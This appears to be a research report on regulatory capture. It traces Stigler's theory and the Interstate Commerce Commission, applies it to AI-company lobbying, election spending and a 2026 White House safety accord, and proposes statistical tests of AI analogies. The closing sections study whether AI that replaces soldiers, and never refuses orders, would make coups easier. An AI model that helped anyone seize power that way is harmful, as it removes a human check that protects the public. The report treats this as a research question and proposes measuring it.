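The state can punish anyone who enters a market or undercuts the official price, which a cartel often cannot do. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit.

Suppose a rule lets five companies raise their prices, so that each gains $100 million a year while 100 million customers lose $6 each. If spending $5 million on lobbying raises the chance of getting the rule by more than five percentage points, a company can expect to more than recover the money within a year. A customer might need an hour to find out about the rule, and her vote would hardly affect the result. So only the companies organise, even though the customers lose $600 million in total and the companies gain $500 million.

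Stigler also explained why industries would rather have barriers against competitors than cash. By his figures, American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year, while a cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. But existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. Small companies also tend to get more than their size would suggest, because politicians care about votes. The smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

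### Truck weights in the 1930s

Stigler tested the theory on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. He also allowed for farmers, who wanted heavy trucks, and for good roads, which heavy trucks would damage less. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states he found

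W = 12.28 + 0.0336F + 0.0287H + 0.2641R,

where *W* is the weight limit in thousands of pounds, *F* the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, *H* the average rail journey in miles, and *R* the percentage of highways with a good surface. If the average rail journey was 100 miles longer, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher.

The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler called all three statistically significant, although road quality was not significant for six-wheel trucks in his own table. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers, gave results he admitted were not robust.

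His most convincing evidence is a simpler rule in Texas and Louisiana that let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the railway. A truck does the same damage to a road wherever it stops, so the rule is hard to explain except as protection for the railways. Even so, the farmers' success in getting higher limits shows that the railways were one of several groups with influence.

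### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The standard case of regulatory capture is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 after farmers and merchants complained about unfair railway rates. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai 2019) traces political scientists' modern study of industry influence to Samuel Huntington's 1952 article on the commission. Huntington argued that the commission had come to depend on the railways for political support and favoured them over their competitors in return. In 1955 Marver Bernstein generalised this into a life cycle in which a regulator starts out vigorous, loses the public's attention and ends up protecting the industry it regulates.

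Both drew on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to see things as the railways did as it grew older.

The historian Gabriel Kolko went further in 1965, arguing that many railway leaders had wanted federal regulation from the start because their cartels kept collapsing into price wars. The Chicago railways' repeated price wars make this plausible, and railways did support a 1903 law against secret discounts. But the industry is unlikely to have written the Act of 1887 itself, because the Act banned pools, the agreements to share traffic or revenue that had held the cartels together.

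In 1971 Albro Martin argued almost the opposite, that regulation had ruined the railways. Congress gave the commission power to set maximum rates in 1906, and the commission then refused increases while wages and prices were rising. Martin thought this left the railways too short of money to invest. The commission had also systematically challenged the railways' rates in the 1890s, when William Morrison was its chairman, according to the Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian research group.

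These accounts conflict less if they describe different decades. The commission challenged rates in the 1890s until the Supreme Court took away most of its power, and it held rates down before the First World War. In 1920 Congress told it to let the railways earn a fair return, and much of Huntington's evidence comes from the years after that. Even then, the commission did not save the railways, and the largest, Penn Central, went bankrupt in 1970.

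Trucking fits Stigler's theory better, though not at first. The industry opposed federal regulation until the mid-1930s, as the Cato Institute also notes. Congress put trucks under the commission in 1935, and the number of licensed carriers then fell steadily while the freight they carried grew enormously. By the late 1960s the commission was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences. When Congress opened the industry to competition in 1980, the licensed companies fought to keep the rules. Economists cited by the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, estimated that consumers gained over $16 billion a year from the deregulation of trucks and railways. Truckers came to profit from regulation they had first resisted, so an industry that profits from a rule did not necessarily ask for it.

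### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a standard of proof in three parts. Anyone alleging capture should:

- say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry deliberately sought the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

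Many well-known claims of capture don't show that the industry caused the policy. Olney's letter records only what one lawyer expected the commission to become. Stigler inferred the purpose of a law from who gained by it, but every regulation moves money from some people to others, so someone always gains. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He suggested that the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive through inertia or because the public likes them. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they find the proof that airlines caused the policy incomplete.

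Capture can also be partial. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public $10 billion a year in benefits, but lobbying weakens it until it brings only $4 billion. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. They call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new one.

Stigler focused mainly on rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

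The standard will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss accept, because companies seldom write down that they are working against the public. It is also hard to say what the public interest requires of a new technology. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging this by the laws Congress has passed. That method can detect an agency ignoring its instructions, but not an industry that captured Congress first. Congress has also passed few laws on AI safety to measure policy against.

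### Early studies of AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

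These interviews record what 17 people believed. They are useful for deciding where to look for company influence, but they do not show that any particular rule changed because a company wanted it to.

Later work has documented some of the same channels. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a proposal for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies, including a vice-president at Meta. Failing to disclose these ties was serious, though the proposal could still be right. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the ideas about AI that dominated six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. This method can show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not who persuaded whom.

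Other writers define capture much more broadly. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) says letting large AI companies significantly influence policy can itself count as capture. By that definition, a company that persuaded legislators to adopt a good safety rule would have captured them.

### Lobbying

Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). This was the most each had spent in a quarter. Many others also lobby on AI. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from this work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

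Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that such figures do not show whether any decision changed, or even which side of a bill a company was on. AI companies lobbied Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against such a ban in July 2025. Anthropic also did not control its regulator in June 2026, when, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), the government halted the launch of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.

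Nvidia's success over chip exports is a better candidate for regulatory capture. In late 2025 the Trump administration let it sell more powerful AI chips to China, and Congress dropped limits on such sales from its annual defence bill, Bloomberg Government reported. Nvidia had lobbied for the change. But people disagree about whether the sales serve the public interest. Supporters thought they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, while opponents thought they would strengthen China's army. Trump also had his own reason to agree, because the government was to receive a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of such chips abroad, so policy has not moved consistently in Nvidia's favour.

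### Election money

Two networks of political groups, both funded largely by people and companies in technology, spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of the races Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
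|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending, $ million | At least 54 | More than 63 |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Donations also do not guarantee a politician's support. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

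Leading the Future's biggest victory was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. The defeat may also have been a warning to legislators whom the group never had to target. Carpenter and Moss list threats of political retaliation among the ways an industry can capture regulators. To show that the warning worked, researchers would have to find legislators who dropped or weakened AI bills because of Bores's defeat.

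The victory also had downsides. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Public opinion was against the group too. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The poll is a possible measure of the public interest, but legislators can't work out from it which rules to pass.

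### Moving between companies and government

Several of Trump's advisers on AI came from the industry. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were technology investors, and Michael Kratsios, who became head of the White House science office, had worked for Scale AI, which supplies training data. People also move from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

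Such moves create a motive to favour the industry, since an official may hope for a job there or sympathise with former colleagues. But they also bring people who understand the technology into government. Officials from the industry do not necessarily favour all of it. Sacks, for example, accused the biggest developers of building a cartel. Stronger evidence of industry control would be an official who began to favour a company once the two were discussing a job, while colleagues facing similar decisions did not.

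### Rules that keep rivals out

Mistral, a French AI company, has accused large developers of seeking rules that would exclude their rivals. Fixed compliance costs could have that effect. If safety audits cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would pay 0.05 per cent of it, while one with $50 million would pay 10 per cent. Mistral has its own interest in weaker rules, and in 2023 it lobbied against binding European rules on models like the ones it sells.

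The best evidence for the charge is that Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. A licence is the kind of barrier Stigler expected industries to want. But Altman also said the rules should not burden smaller companies, and Congress never created the agency. By March 2025, as Exame notes, OpenAI was proposing relief from regulation in return for working with the government, so the company had given critics grounds for both accusations.

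The state laws that large developers have supported do not fit Mistral's charge well. Anthropic endorsed California's September 2025 law, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's most demanding requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so small rivals avoid most of the cost. The oil quotas Stigler described also favoured small companies, perhaps for the same political reasons.

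These laws give more support to the charge that developers want weak rules. In 2024 California's legislature had passed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and the governor vetoed it.

New York changed its law between the legislature's vote in June 2025 and the governor's approval in December. The first version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final version, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the first version, so this case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than most cases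 in AI. However, the governor also wanted the law to match California's, which alone may have produced much the same text.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page safety accord. It calls on each company to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No court can enforce the accord. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

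The accord's wording is also weak. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies notes that the signatories only "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows for these standards to become law later, in which case the companies would have drafted their own regulation.

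That would not necessarily be capture, since the companies know the technology best and might write good standards. The accord also didn't replace a stricter federal rule, so it is hard to argue that signing it moved policy away from the public interest. And Trump had promised to loosen AI regulation before voters elected him. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when voters have approved it than when an agency starts it by itself.

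The more serious worry, which follows from Olney's letter, is that nominal supervision will satisfy the public and so prevent real supervision. Whether that happens depends on what the companies do next. They would be following Olney's advice if they cited the accord as a reason for Congress not to require outside audits. Amodei, who signed the accord, has since said that only a law could secure wide compliance.

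## How the expectations could be tested on historical data

Few predictions about AI based on history are stated so that evidence could prove them wrong, a standard Carpenter and Moss set for claims about regulatory capture. Someone who predicts that AI will cause a race like the one before 1914 can decide afterwards which resemblance mattered, so almost any outcome will fit. A researcher can make the analogy testable by defining its terms before looking at the results.

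### From an analogy to a test

Some people fear that competition over AI will push the United States and China towards war. A version that could be tested on historical data is that a confrontation between strategic rivals is at least twice as likely to become a war if both were already building up their forces. This version is testable because the parties, the outcome and the size of the effect are specified. The researcher should also specify what result would count against it, such as a risk ratio below 1.5.

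The next step is to define the reference class with a rule instead of a list of famous cases. A rule such as "all confrontations between strategic rivals from 1816 to 2014" includes rivalries that most people have forgotten. Researchers also have to settle on one definition of a build-up at this stage. If they try ten unrelated definitions, they have a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one link that is "significant" at the 5 per cent level, even if none exists. Publishing a dated plan beforehand makes it harder to report only the definition that produced a link. This protects historical research less than it protects a medical trial, because researchers already know how the major historical cases ended.

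Researchers then have to code the cases, which means turning documents into entries such as "mutual build-up: yes". *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) used Finland's official register of cartels, which were legal there until the early 1990s. Four researchers separately read the files on eight randomly chosen cartels and compared their notes before writing the rules for coding the rest.

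Raw agreement between coders can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two coders each answer "no" for 90 per cent of cases. They would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. If they agree 85 per cent of the time, they have achieved only a sixth of the possible improvement over chance: (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. A score this low means their coding rules need rewriting.

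The result should also be compared with a baseline for the same kind of event. Benmelech and Monteiro found that countries were in conflict about 26 per cent of the time, but most of this was civil war. Each of their observations covers one country in one year, and only 3 per cent involved conflict between states. Comparing arms races between states with the 26 per cent figure would make those races look misleadingly safe.

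Finally, the researcher tests the result on cases that were not used to choose the definitions. It is best to hold back whole rivalries or whole wars, because if pairs of opponents from the Second World War are in both halves of the data, the second half partly repeats the first. New events are even better, since nobody could have fitted the definitions to them, but they can be slow to accumulate. For example, the European Commission made three cartel decisions in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021*.

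### The data and their gaps

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* is the longest record of disputes between states, covering 1816 to 2014. The project's *COW War Data, 1816* stops in 2007, so a study that needs both datasets cannot use the last seven years of the dispute data.

Researchers disagree about how accurate the dispute records are. Gibler and Miller rebuilt them after finding "an overwhelming number of errors". An earlier revision by Gibler, Miller and Little, in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, changed more than 72 per cent of the original data and recommended dropping 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent of the total. The Correlates of War Project has accepted only some outside corrections. For a 2007 update, it investigated complaints about nearly 150 disputes and changed 74. A result that holds in only one version of the data is weak evidence,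 so the plan should name the version it uses and commit to repeating the test on the other.

SIPRI's *Sources and methods* describes military spending data from 1949 to 2025, but SIPRI publishes no estimates for China before 1989. Our World in Data (2026) notes that there is no meaningful world total before 1988 because data for the Soviet Union are missing. This makes the series a poor source for the main arms race of the Cold War. The series is also weak on AI, because SIPRI says outsiders can only make educated guesses about China's military research spending, where much of the early work on military AI would appear. SIPRI also warns that spending measures the resources an army uses, which may not match what the army can do.

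The American Antitrust Institute describes John Connor's list of illegal cartels, which covers 1990 to 2019, as the largest known collection on modern price-fixing. An OECD database covers more than 200 cartels that authorities in about 50 jurisdictions investigated between 2012 and 2018. It builds on Connor's work, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The European Commission's decisions give more detail on how cartels worked, but they are sometimes published only after a long delay. When the newest entries in the Commission's *Cartels cases statistics* dated from December 2023, three of that year's four decisions still had no public text.

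The lists of coups overlap as well. The Cline Center built its list partly from earlier ones and later added events from Powell and Thyne's. V-Dem, a research project on democracy, covers slower changes in who holds power. It asks experts to rate features of political systems, such as whether officials apply the law impartially. Usually five or more experts rate each feature, and V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range for the result. None of these sources shows which industry influenced which official. American lobbying filings come closer. Since the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies have had to report their lobbying spending and the issues they lobbied on, though not which side they took.

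| | Expectation about AI | Historical test | Data, years and gaps | Result that would count against it | AI measure to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms races | A US–China race in AI makes war between them more likely | Compare rivals' confrontations with and without a mutual build-up | Correlates of War Project, 1816–2014, disputed coding; SIPRI, 1949–2025, no China before 1989 | In held-back rivalries, wars are no more common after a build-up | Military spending on AI, and armed incidents between the two countries |
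| Collusion | Developers can keep a slowdown pact if they can check on one another | Compare how long cartels lasted with and without monitoring | Hyytinen and colleagues, 1951–1990, legal cartels only; European Commission decisions, discovered cartels only | Monitored cartels break up just as quickly | Each developer's largest training run, compared with the agreed limit |
| Factional conflict | AI that replaces soldiers makes it easier to seize power | Compare refusals of orders in failed and successful coups | Cline Center, 1945–2026, and Powell and Thyne, 1950–2026; undiscovered plots missing | Refusals are as common in successful coups | How many people must approve an armed machine's actions |
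| Capture | Large developers steer AI rules away from the public interest | Compare decisions on heavily lobbied rules with decisions on similar rules | US lobbying filings, since 1996, no positions; V-Dem, 1789–2025, no detail by industry | Heavily lobbied rules move no further towards the industry | Changes between draft and final AI rules that companies requested in writing |

The AI measures also need thresholds and dates, and they must be specific to AI. V-Dem lowered the United States from 0.75 to 0.57 on its Liberal Democracy index in 2025. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger fall from the previous year. The decline mostly reflected weaker limits on the executive, a less secure rule of law and less freedom of expression. AI had not replaced American soldiers or judges in 2025, so another similar fall would be weak evidence about AI-enabled coups unless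 AI had clearly done work that people would once have refused to do.

### How many cases a test needs

Miller found that 21 per cent of confrontations that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with about 8 per cent of those that did not. A researcher planning a study to detect such a gap chooses a significance level and a power. A 5 per cent significance level means a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists, and 80 per cent power means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that size if it is real.

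Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two rates and *p* their average. The number of disputes needed in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.08 and 0.21, the top of the fraction is about 1.92 and the bottom is 0.0169, so each group needs about 114 disputes. Miller had only 95 disputes after a build-up, but his very large comparison group compensated for this. If we knew the ordinary rate was exactly 8 per cent, about 46 disputes after a build-up would be enough.

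Technology races between great powers are much rarer. There is no agreed list, but obvious candidates include ironclad warships, dreadnoughts, the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, long-range missiles, the Moon landing and missile defence. A generous count might reach twelve. If each race counted as one case and the ordinary rate of war was known to be 8 per cent, at least four of the twelve would have to end in war for the result to pass the test. If the true rate for races were 21 per cent, this would happen only about 23 per cent of the time, so a study of all twelve would probably miss the effect. Several of the races were also between the United States and the Soviet Union, so they are not really separate cases.

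Tests on cartels can also have too few cases. Hyytinen and colleagues had information on the contract terms of 71 Finnish cartels, and 30 per cent of the contracts provided for monitoring. A researcher would need to observe nearly 80 break-ups to detect a halving of the yearly break-up rate with the same power, so 71 cartels would be too few even if every one had ended during the study.

### What a few cases can still show

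When there are few cases, researchers can compare pairs that are alike in most ways but differ in the feature being studied. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed both the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union broke both. The violations differed in how easily they could be detected. Satellites revealed a radar that violated the ABM Treaty before it was finished, while the biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until 1989.

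The countries and the year were the same, so neither can explain the different results. This makes ease of detection a more likely explanation but does not prove it, because the United States had given up its own biological weapons and so had less to threaten the Soviet Union with if it caught the Soviets cheating.

Researchers can also trace a mechanism within a single case. The dates of the arms build-up and the 1998 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia don't settle whether the build-up helped cause the fighting. If it did, minutes of meetings might show commanders urging an attack before the other side's new weapons arrived. Suppose a researcher would find such minutes 40 per cent of the time if the build-up helped cause the war, and 10 per cent of the time if it did not. A researcher who starts out undecided should become 80 per cent confident in the build-up explanation after finding them.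 If a thorough search finds nothing, that confidence should fall to 40 per cent. The researcher has to set the 40 and 10 per cent estimates before opening the archive, or they will adjust them to fit what they find.

For events that have barely begun, such as voluntary pauses by AI companies, a wide initial estimate can be updated as evidence arrives. Suppose someone has no idea what share of announced pauses will last as long as promised, and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If companies keep *k* of the next *n* pauses, the new average estimate is

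(k + 1) / (n + 2).

After three kept pauses and one broken one, the estimated share of pauses that are kept is 4/6, or 67 per cent. This estimate is still very uncertain, with a 90 per cent chance that the true share lies between about 34 and 92 per cent.

A sceptic such as Dasdan might start with an average of 20 per cent, held about as firmly as if he had already seen a few failures. Under the formula (k + 1) / (n + 5), the same four events would raise his estimate to 44 per cent. The two people's estimates would then be about 22 percentage points apart, down from 30. Anthropic's training delay could become the first of these events in January 2027, if everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as keeping to it.

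### Hidden cases, linked cases and coders who know the ending

Some cartels and plots never come to light. Hyytinen and colleagues accounted for this in Finnish cartel data with a hidden Markov model. In the model, an industry either has a cartel or does not in any given year, but researchers can tell which only in some years. They estimated how likely a cartel is to survive another year, how likely a new one is to form, and how likely the register is to reveal whether an industry has a cartel. Their estimates are the values that best fit the whole record, including the years in which an industry's status is unknown.

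On average, a cartel had an 88 per cent chance of surviving another year, and an industry without one had a 23 per cent chance of forming one. If the register shows a cartel in 1960 and in 1964 but has no information for the years between, these rates imply a roughly 83 per cent chance that the cartel operated throughout. This assumes the register was as likely to miss a year with a cartel as a year without one. Without such a model, a researcher would have to ignore the gap or guess what happened during it.

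In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration*, Harrington and Wei modelled how illegal cartels form, collapse and get caught, and used the model to put bounds on the bias from studying only discovered cartels. Hyytinen and colleagues give the corrected average duration as 5.3 to 6.8 years for cartels convicted in the United States. Researchers studying coups can include the conspiracies on the Cline Center's list, and those studying arms races could look for large military programmes that parliaments refused to fund.

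Counting linked cases separately, such as pairs of states in the same dispute, makes a sample look larger than it is. According to the Correlates of War Project, about 300 disputes between 1993 and 2001 produced over 500 pairs of opposing states. The project systematically records which states acted directly against each other only for disputes since 1993. For earlier disputes, researchers have to look this up or assume that every state on one side confronted every state on the other.

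Statisticians can estimate how much information the links remove. If cases come in groups of *m* and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of cases is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, Miller's 95 cases would provide only as much information as 38 independent ones, fewer than the 46 needed even with a perfectly known baseline. Researchers can correct for this by treating each rivalry or war as one unit when they calculate uncertainty, although they then have less chance of detecting a real effect.

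Coders who know how a case ended may judge it differently because of that knowledge. A coder who knows that war broke out in 1914 will probably find the naval race more threatening than one who doesn't. Expert ratings can have the same problem. According to V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026), experts can revise old ratings when they come across better information. This should make the ratings more accurate, but by then an expert may also know that a government collapsed. A researcher who wants to know what the warning signs looked like at the time should use an edition published before the outcome. Researchers should not mix editions, because V-Dem warns that scores from different editions are not directly comparable.

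For older events, an assistant can prepare case summaries that leave out names and dates and stop before the outcome. Language models could code these summaries cheaply, but, like human coders, they have learned how these events turned out and may recognise the First World War from a description of two navies. Researchers should therefore ask each coder, human or machine, to guess the case and its outcome afterwards. If the guesses are much better than chance, the summaries have not hidden the cases well enough.

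### A study of refused orders

Researchers could use existing records to test Forethought's assumption that human refusal often stops people from seizing power. They would draw 50 failed and 50 successful coups, matched by the leader's rank and the decade, from Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's list of 474. For each coup, coders would record whether anyone refused, delayed or ignored an important order from the plotters before the outcome was clear.

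If refusals occurred in 60 per cent of failed coups and 30 per cent of successful ones, 42 coups in each group would give the study the usual 80 per cent statistical power. The other eight allow for cases with poor records. If the rates were 60 and 55 per cent, the study would need more than 1,500 coups in each group, far more than the world has had since 1945. The study could therefore detect only a large effect of refusal. That is still useful, because machines that never refuse could transform the chances of a coup only if refusal has a large effect.

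The historical records are likely to be biased towards Forethought's argument. Failed plotters often go on trial, where witnesses describe who disobeyed them, while successful plotters can leave disobedience out of the official history. Refusals would therefore look more common in failed coups even if they were not, so finding no difference between failed and successful coups would be more convincing than finding one. Researchers could reduce this bias by using only coups for which both sides left memoirs or testimony, but the sample would be smaller and less typical.

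This study may be new. The best-known lists classify coups by their outcome and by who led them, and no count of refusals across both failed and successful coups seems to be in common use. Erica De Bruin found in 2018 that coups were more likely to fail against rulers who kept several separate armed forces, which fits the idea that plotters need other armed people to stand aside. The first step would be to search the research on disobedience in armies and ask the people who maintain the coup lists whether anyone has already tried it. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's list ends in 2020, so coups since then, including the failed attempts in Benin and Niger, could serve as the held-back cases.
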